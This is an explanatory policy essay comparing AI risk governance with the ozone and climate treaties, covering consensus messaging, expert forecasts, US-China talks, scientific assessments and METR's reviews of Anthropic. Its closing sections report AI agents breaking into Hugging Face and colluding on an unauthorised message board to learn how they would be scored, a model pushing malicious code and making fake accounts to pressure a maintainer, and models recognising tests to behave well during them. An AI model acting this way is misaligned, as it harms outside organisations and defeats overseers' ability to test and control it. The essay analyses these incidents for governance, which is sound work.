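In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no good substitute. Once companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they had a reason to look for alternatives, and several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes four months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. AT&T announced a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. Nortel and IBM changed their manufacturing so that they no longer needed CFCs. Benedick reports that these solutions arrived sooner and cost much less than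 experts had predicted.

The treaty also discouraged free-riding by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Under Article 4 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, members stopped buying CFCs from those countries and later stopped selling to them, so a country outside the treaty lost both customers and suppliers. India and China still held back because of the cost of switching. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on that the issue was a "rich man's problem". Rich countries then created a fund to pay for the switch in poorer ones, and India and China joined.

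The United States also saw more reason to act on CFCs than it ever has on climate. Its government estimated at the time that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, even if no other country replaced them.

Some of this could work for AI. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would similarly make it hard for countries that don't join to buy AI chips. That would put pressure on any country that can't make its own, though China increasingly can. A fund could give poorer countries access to safe models. But a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals would see no substitute for it.

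### Telling people what scientists agree on

Psychologists have tested whether telling people what climate scientists think makes them more likely to support action. According to their gateway belief model, learning that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming makes people more likely to believe it themselves and to worry about it, and those changes then increase their support for action.

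University of Amsterdam's *Scientific consensus can strengthen pro-climate attitudes in society* (2024) describes the broadest test, a 27-country experiment by Većkalov and colleagues. More than 10,000 people first estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some then read that 97% agree. Others read both that figure and that 88% of climate scientists regard climate change as a crisis, while a control group read about something unrelated. Everyone answered the questions again afterward.

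The 97% message improved people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, moving the average reader from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 68th. It changed their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, a move to about the 52nd to 54th percentile. Worry rose by a similarly small amount, though that result is less certain. The message did not directly increase support for public action, and adding that scientists see a crisis made no further difference. The message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less or leaned to the right, so it didn't deepen political divisions. The participants were volunteers recruited online, not representative samples of their countries.

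*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools nine studies with 12,975 participants and finds, more hopefully, that consensus messages do increase support for public action. In the model, people correct their estimate of the consensus, then believe and worry a little more, and then support action a little more. But the evidence for the last step relies heavily on a correlation between worry and support, which may have other causes, such as people's politics, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

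In the United States, Jan Voelkel and colleagues compared the ten most-cited kinds of climate message in a single large experiment. According to Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, messages about scientific consensus had the strongest effect on belief that the world has warmed, but the effect was only a few percentage points. Several messages shifted attitudes in both parties, but none made people more willing to give money to environmental organisations. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reports that people who learned how widely others support climate policies remembered it but did not support the policies much more themselves.

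This suggests that even a near-unanimous expert statement on AI risk would change what people think experts believe far more than what they would pay for. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested consensus messages on AI, but it measured support for beneficial uses, not concern about dangers. AI experts also agree far less widely on the danger than climate scientists do on warming.

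### Organised doubt

People underestimate the climate consensus partly because companies worked to hide it. The Global Climate Coalition, backed by American oil, coal and car companies, campaigned against limits on emissions throughout the 1990s. In 1995 its own technical advisers told it that nobody could deny the basic science of the greenhouse effect. Opponents of limits also cited the Heidelberg Appeal, a statement signed by more than 4,000 scientists, as proof that most scientists rejected the danger, but Benedick points out that it doesn't mention the climate. Such a campaign can put off a decision by making the science look unsettled, without winning the scientific argument.

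Benedick also criticises some environmental groups for exaggerating the case for global warming after the hot summer of 1988. He argues that the public lost interest when the predicted disasters didn't arrive soon. In the ozone negotiations, he had insisted that American negotiators never overstate the science, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against them. People who attach dates to an AI catastrophe run the same risk, because the public remembers a missed date more easily than a probability.

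AI companies are mostly a poor match for oil companies, because Amodei, Altman and Musk have all backed a call to slow frontier development, whereas most oil executives in the 1990s denied that climate change was a problem. Critics instead accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful or to keep out competitors.

American CFC producers are a closer match for AI companies. They came to support a common rule but would not act alone, and AI companies likewise ask for rules that bind their rivals. In early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after the new findings, the company announced that it would stop. But DuPont could expect to sell the replacement, while an AI company that stops at a safe level of capability may have nothing better to sell.

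A company can also warn about a danger and still oppose a particular law meant to reduce it. Altman asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023, and the next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. So the companies' warnings are some evidence that the danger is real, since warnings invite regulation, but poor evidence of which regulations they would accept. Chip makers and investors have the more usual motive to play down the danger, because they profit from more AI whoever builds it.

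### Cutting emissions and adapting to warming

The two main parts of climate policy are mitigation, which means cutting emissions to limit warming, and adaptation, which means preparing for the warming that happens anyway, for instance with sea walls and drought-tolerant crops. Restricting AI or slowing its development resembles mitigation, and preparing society for it resembles adaptation.

The incentives in climate policy are fairly similar to those in AI governance. A country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with everyone, but a city that builds a sea wall keeps most of the benefit for itself. Adaptation therefore doesn't need a treaty, though poor countries can't afford much of it. Securing a power grid against AI-assisted attacks doesn't need a treaty either.

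For years many climate campaigners avoided talking about adaptation because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. The two turned out to depend on each other, because each degree of warming makes adaptation harder and more expensive. Restricting AI and preparing for its misuse can support each other in the same way. A society that can withstand ordinary misuse can reserve its restrictions for the few capabilities it couldn't survive.

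Adapting to AI is harder than adapting to climate change in one way, because attackers look for the weakest point in a defence and will change their methods once it starts to work. Engineers who design a sea wall face no such opponent, and they can estimate how high the water will rise in 50 years.

### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists measure warming and emissions in agreed units. Human-caused warming had reached 1.38°C in 2025 and was growing by about 0.27°C a decade, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. A tonne of CO₂ has the same effect wherever it comes from, so governments can compare their emissions and divide up a total. AI governance has no such unit. Inspectors can count chips and computations, but these are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

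Good measurements don't guarantee a warning, though. Chlorine over Antarctica tripled without any visible effect on ozone, but once chlorine passed two parts per billion, ozone collapsed. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellite data hadn't revealed the collapse because the satellites' computers rejected readings so far below model predictions. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a strange test result as a fault in the test.

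AI also changes far faster than the climate or climate diplomacy. The ozone treaty's reviews could be four years apart because CFCs build up slowly. At the recent average rate of decline, the price of a given AI capability would fall almost 29,000-fold in four years. A limit on AI would need reviews every few months, and officials would need the power to change it between meetings of heads of government.

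Damage from climate change and from advanced AI is hard to undo, but in different ways. UN officials now accept that warming will pass 1.5°C, and hope to bring it back down later by removing CO₂ from the air. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal technologies take out less CO₂ in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. But no single tonne of CO₂ matters much, so a government that acts late can still prevent most of the warming that would otherwise follow. With AI, one published model could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can recall a model after it is published.

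The last difference makes agreement on AI easier, at least at first. China, the United States and India together produced just under half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, according to figures in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026), so a climate agreement needs dozens of other countries too. The United States and China alone have most of the world's AI compute, so the two governments could largely control frontier AI between them. Either could also wreck the agreement by leaving. The advantage of needing so few countries disappears once a capability runs on ordinary computers.

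## Who accepts that the risk is real and why others do not

Governments that disagree about climate policy at least start from a finding that nearly every climate scientist accepts. AI has no equivalent, partly because "the risk is real" combines four claims that people can accept or reject separately:

1. Very capable AI is coming soon.
2. It could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control.
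3. Its capabilities will spread to many people.
4. Government policy could reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

Dodge and Hochberg accept the first claim and use it against the fourth, because they don't want the United States to limit a technology that makes states much more powerful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the third claim and treat it as a reason not to rely on restriction. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models hacked in summer 2026, so he already knows that AI can do damage. But he told the UN Security Council in September that the bigger risk is control by a few companies and countries, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. His team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team switched to a Chinese open-weight model.

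Someone who is 70% confident of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, is only 24% confident of all four. They can agree with most of what a worried researcher says and still oppose a treaty. But some policies don't depend on all four claims. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes sense even if very capable AI is decades away.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 AI experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do in the next five years. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

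If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. It put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and at 16.6% for the effects of competition between developers. Even with practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

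These results are less alarming than they sound, because one very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. If the risks were independent, the panel's figures would imply nearly a 90% chance of at least one catastrophe by the end of 2030. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the calculation shows how broad the definition is. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise. They are good evidence that many specialists expect serious harm soon, but they provide little evidence about extinction.

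Earlier surveys asked about much worse outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Their answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their date for a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated was 2116.

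In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047. Kokotajlo's date of 2028 is for a narrower milestone, the full automation of AI research, but a gap of about two decades means that informed people disagree deeply even about the first claim.

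The panel's dates may be too late, judging by its near-term forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Expecting more from AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried about it. Among the panel's experts, 57.5% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

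### What the public expects

Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Their most common fear was job loss, at 64%, followed by people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, at 56%. According to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese report on the poll, many more people worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI getting out of control. It also reports that 71% wanted regulation and only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build. So most Americans already accept that somebody should govern AI, but for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. And because respondents give up nothing by supporting regulation in a poll, their answers don't show how much inconvenience voters would accept.

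In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). On average, staff thought AI could do 75% of their work by then, while employed US adults thought it could do 28% of theirs.

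Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues also found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less. Different experience of the technology may explain some of the gap in expectations. Anthropic's staff also chose to work there and have a financial interest in its success, which could make them too optimistic about its products.

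People would start to agree about unemployment as they saw AI improve, but they may not do the same about catastrophe. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested a similar route to agreement about catastrophe with people who had studied the subject, and the results were discouraging.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), FRI recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

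For eight weeks in April and May 2023, sceptics and worried participants read background material, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
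|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question afterwards | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
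| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics had little to do with it. Six members lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to react to GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other would.

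The sceptics and the worried group both thought powerful AI was very likely this century. They still disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory, while the worried group started from the precedent of many large mammals dying out after humans arrived.

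The sceptics and the worried group disagreed most about AI acting on its own, and their estimates of the chance that it would intentionally cause human extinction differed 600-fold. They were much closer on misuse, which the sceptics thought more likely to badly damage human well-being than the worried group did. A government that wants support from both groups could therefore start with misuse.

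### Why near-term evidence would change little

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events by 2030 that might change people's minds, and turned the best into forecasting questions. The question that would bring most pairs of opponents closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

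A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. But the sceptics gave "yes" only a 1% chance, while the worried group gave it 25%. A "no" would lower the worried group's median estimate of catastrophe only from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, in expectation, close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the worried group.

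This is partly arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also expect a 20% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because the current estimate would then have to be at least 0.2%. Surprising evidence could still move sceptics a long way by their own standards, but they would remain far below the other side's estimates.

Other evidence could make agreement harder. Participants were almost evenly split on whether economic growth above 15% a year would suggest that catastrophe was more likely, because AI was powerful, or less likely, because people could control it. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. The sceptics gave more weight to the views of other superforecasters.

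The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how persuadable most people are. But it shows that two months of patient, paid discussion may not be enough to persuade people with settled views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts from its 2022 tournament with events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from specialists. These results count against the sceptics' view of how fast AI would improve.

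Accuracy on the 38 questions doesn't settle which side is right about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the best forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the worst. METR (2025) and FRI also ran a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect in several hypothetical scenarios. This at least separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what would follow.

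### The sceptics' case

Most of the sceptics in FRI's project thought a dangerous system in a laboratory would take a long time to make the world dangerous, though they didn't think AI was weak. Self-driving cars handled most situations years before they could handle the rare ones, and AI that does 95% of mental work could similarly leave important jobs to people for decades. Robots break down, customers keep old products, and companies take years to reorganise. One sceptic argued that anything widely used in 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023. On this view, people will see the danger while they still have time to deal with it.

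Extinction would also require many things to go wrong in succession. Somebody would have to build a superintelligence, and it would have to have a goal incompatible with human survival, defeat every attempt to stop it, and reach people in the remotest places. If there were ten such steps, each with even odds, the chance of all ten happening would be about one in a thousand, which was the sceptics' original median. They also saw no good reason to expect such a goal, since an AI could have almost any goal and most don't require killing everyone. Another sceptic compared killing every human to hunting down every cockroach on Earth, and asked who would go to the trouble.

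Some people doubt the risk because earlier predictions of harm did not come true. One participant cited the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos in January 2000. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, but little harm followed when it came out. Individual forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, which gives this doubt some support.

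Sceptics conclude that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people, because the theory of AI takeover can't yet be checked by experiment or mathematics. A persuasive story about how a takeover might happen is therefore a poor basis for estimating its probability and a worse one for making laws. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly want stronger justification for more extraordinary measures. Some of those asking for laws would also benefit from them. Roytburg notes that the testing and verification requirements Anthropic and OpenAI support would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet, which is close to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

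### The worried side's reply

Some of the worried participants thought the delay in adopting AI was the sceptics' best point. The delay is a good reason to doubt forecasts of explosive economic growth, but not to feel safe from misuse, because attackers can use AI without reorganising a company first. Slow adoption can also increase the risk from misuse if it delays defences.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, because survival also requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve alignment, every leading company has to use the solution, and governments have to stop anyone who won't. The steps to catastrophe aren't independent either, because a system capable enough to escape its operators is probably also good at the later steps. It might not need robots, since it could get people to act for it by paying, deceiving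 or blackmailing them.

An AI system could cause a disaster without hating anyone. Whatever its final goal, it can usually pursue that goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. People have wiped out many species without wanting to, by using the land. This explains how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, but the sceptics are right that we can't use the argument alone to estimate how often it would.

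Past warnings of disasters that did not happen are weaker evidence against AI risk than they seem. Companies and governments spent years repairing software before 2000, so the lack of major Y2K failures may show that the warnings worked. Expecting little change also led superforecasters to badly underestimate AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad.

Some sceptics accept that the risk could be serious even if its probability is low. One called a 1% risk high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, even the 1% chance means an expected loss of 48 million lives. That justifies a good deal of spending on prevention, but not every possible measure, such as a halt lasting decades.

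CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide what kind of uncertainty people face. Its example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Asked how confident to be in rolling a star, someone might answer 1/6, because only one star is known, but asked whether a star could come up, they might answer 4/6, because the unseen sides could also be stars. CSET thinks this kind of ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. If so, part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% may come from how each group treats what nobody knows, and neither number should decide policy by itself.

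Commercial interest could explain why Amodei and Altman warn about AI, but not why Yoshua Bengio, the academic computer scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, is worried. Researchers can have interests too, including grants from foundations that care about the risk, so looking at motives is a poor way for either side to settle whether the risk is real.

The sceptics are most convincing when they doubt that extinction is likely this century, and least convincing about large-scale misuse, which could happen without a hostile AI or a transformed economy.

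### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments both accept that AI can be dangerous, but each sees the other as a large part of the problem. President Trump says the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The United States accuses China of maliciously extracting capabilities from American models, while China accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to create an American monopoly.

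When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he said it would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and the Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". These reactions don't show that Beijing dismisses the danger, because Amodei had combined a warning about AI with a plan to hold China back. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI.

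Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Two days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the meeting he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and described the Department of Justice as his guardrail. Xi, standing beside him, then said that AI development must remain "under human control".

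American officials were more cautious than their president. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. The administration would have had little reason to propose this, or to order restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, if it had seen no danger.

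Xi's words committed China to very little. His government wants the United States to loosen its chip controls, and it gains influence when other countries adopt Chinese open-weight models. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology. Many governments could accept that AI is dangerous and still see American restrictions as the greater threat to them.

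So the two governments disagree more about whose restraint would reduce the danger than about whether AI is dangerous. Samm Sacks, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create room for cooperation just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Bessent's proposal implies that it does, but Trump's public statements that week did not.

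## How disagreement about the risk could be resolved

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument, although each side understood the other well. If discussion isn't enough, the two sides need evidence that both will accept. It could come from a joint scientific assessment, a test whose interpretation they agree on beforehand, a serious incident, or a record of whose forecasts came true.

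### Joint scientific assessments

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned a regular summary of what scientists know about advanced AI. The second edition of this *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. More than 30 people wrote it, led by Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, then government-nominated advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a full draft. The writers considered the comments but had the final say. Governments therefore have less control over this report than over the climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line, but they also haven't committed themselves to its findings.

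The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so people who want opposite policies can work on it together. Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Hendrycks, who wants to restrict dangerous models, and Toner, who thinks that is the wrong approach, reviewed it informally. They don't have to agree with every sentence, but a reader who trusts only one side can see that the other side didn't write it alone.

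The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any country. They include two Americans and two Chinese researchers. Members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests, and the UN cannot review or approve their findings.

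| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A writing team chaired by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Governments' part | 29 countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
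| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | May not prescribe policy |

In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that nobody has reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel can't tell governments what to do, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told them "do not wait" when he welcomed its findings (UN News, *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*, 2026).

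Experts from the United States, China and Russia were able to agree on that much, which is useful. But the report represents a "broad consensus" in which no member had to endorse every point, and its summary gives no probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.12% and someone who thinks it is 20% could both sign it. An assessment like this can persuade a government that the danger deserves attention, but it does little to bring those two estimates closer together.

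Assessments go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, one model could handle tasks of about three hours. The UN panel can issue short briefs between its annual reports, which should help keep its assessments current. Agreement between the panel and the February assessment is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio leads both and they share some contributors.

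The main weakness of both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel is their lack of US support. The 29 countries that nominated advisers to the report include China but not the United States. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to publish rules for handling differences of opinion, which will matter a great deal once the panel moves from general warnings to estimates.

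### Tests agreed in advance

People can usually find a reason to dismiss a surprising test result. Those who disagree about the risk can make this harder by writing down beforehand which result would change their minds, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants did this when they said how they would respond if METR found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The method works only if both sides trust the tester, the wording leaves little to argue about, and dangerous models get different results from safe ones.

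This last condition is getting harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well during it but differently in ordinary use.

Two opponents can keep a promise to update on a test result and still learn very little from it if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose they agree that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that a safe model would pass the test 95% of the time, and that a dangerous one would pass 20% of the time. Both should then lower their estimate of the danger to 5% if the model passes and raise it to 80% if it fails. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 19%, and a failure raises it only to 33%.

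Testers can partly get around this by studying how a model behaves in real work, what happens inside it, and how the developer trained it. They need the developer's cooperation for all three, and METR has been getting more of it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

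#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. It listed as a limitation that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

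Both sceptics and worried readers can cite METR, the former for its conclusion and the latter for its reasons. The reasons matter more for policy, because a finding that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

The review also shows why access to internal evidence matters. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

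METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but readers got less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race. But the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for much of what it saw. Even the people with full access were unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

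Anthropic set an early-warning threshold in advance for AI that automates AI research, but this didn't prevent disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a threshold is unlikely to settle a disagreement if the developer can both revise it and judge whether it has been crossed.

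Amodei has promised METR or a similar group "ongoing, employee-like access", and compares this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank can't remove its supervisors, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR also has few staff, and it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

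METR disclosed these ties itself and has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. Still, people who think AI companies exaggerate the danger and people who think they hide it have equal reason to distrust a reviewer close to those companies. A test that both sides accept in advance probably needs an evaluator that neither the company nor its critics can dismiss, and for now a government institute such as AISI comes closest.

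### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

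The same month, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

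Anthropic also searched its own records. Its 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these cases. Anthropic later found the fourth among transcripts the first search had missed, then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

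#### How institutions and the public responded

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". Anthropic told the organisations its models had affected, and AISI stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where METR's president gave evidence. Bessent made his proposal to China on reporting AI incidents the same month. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide what precautions a careful AI company should take, but that could take years. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December.

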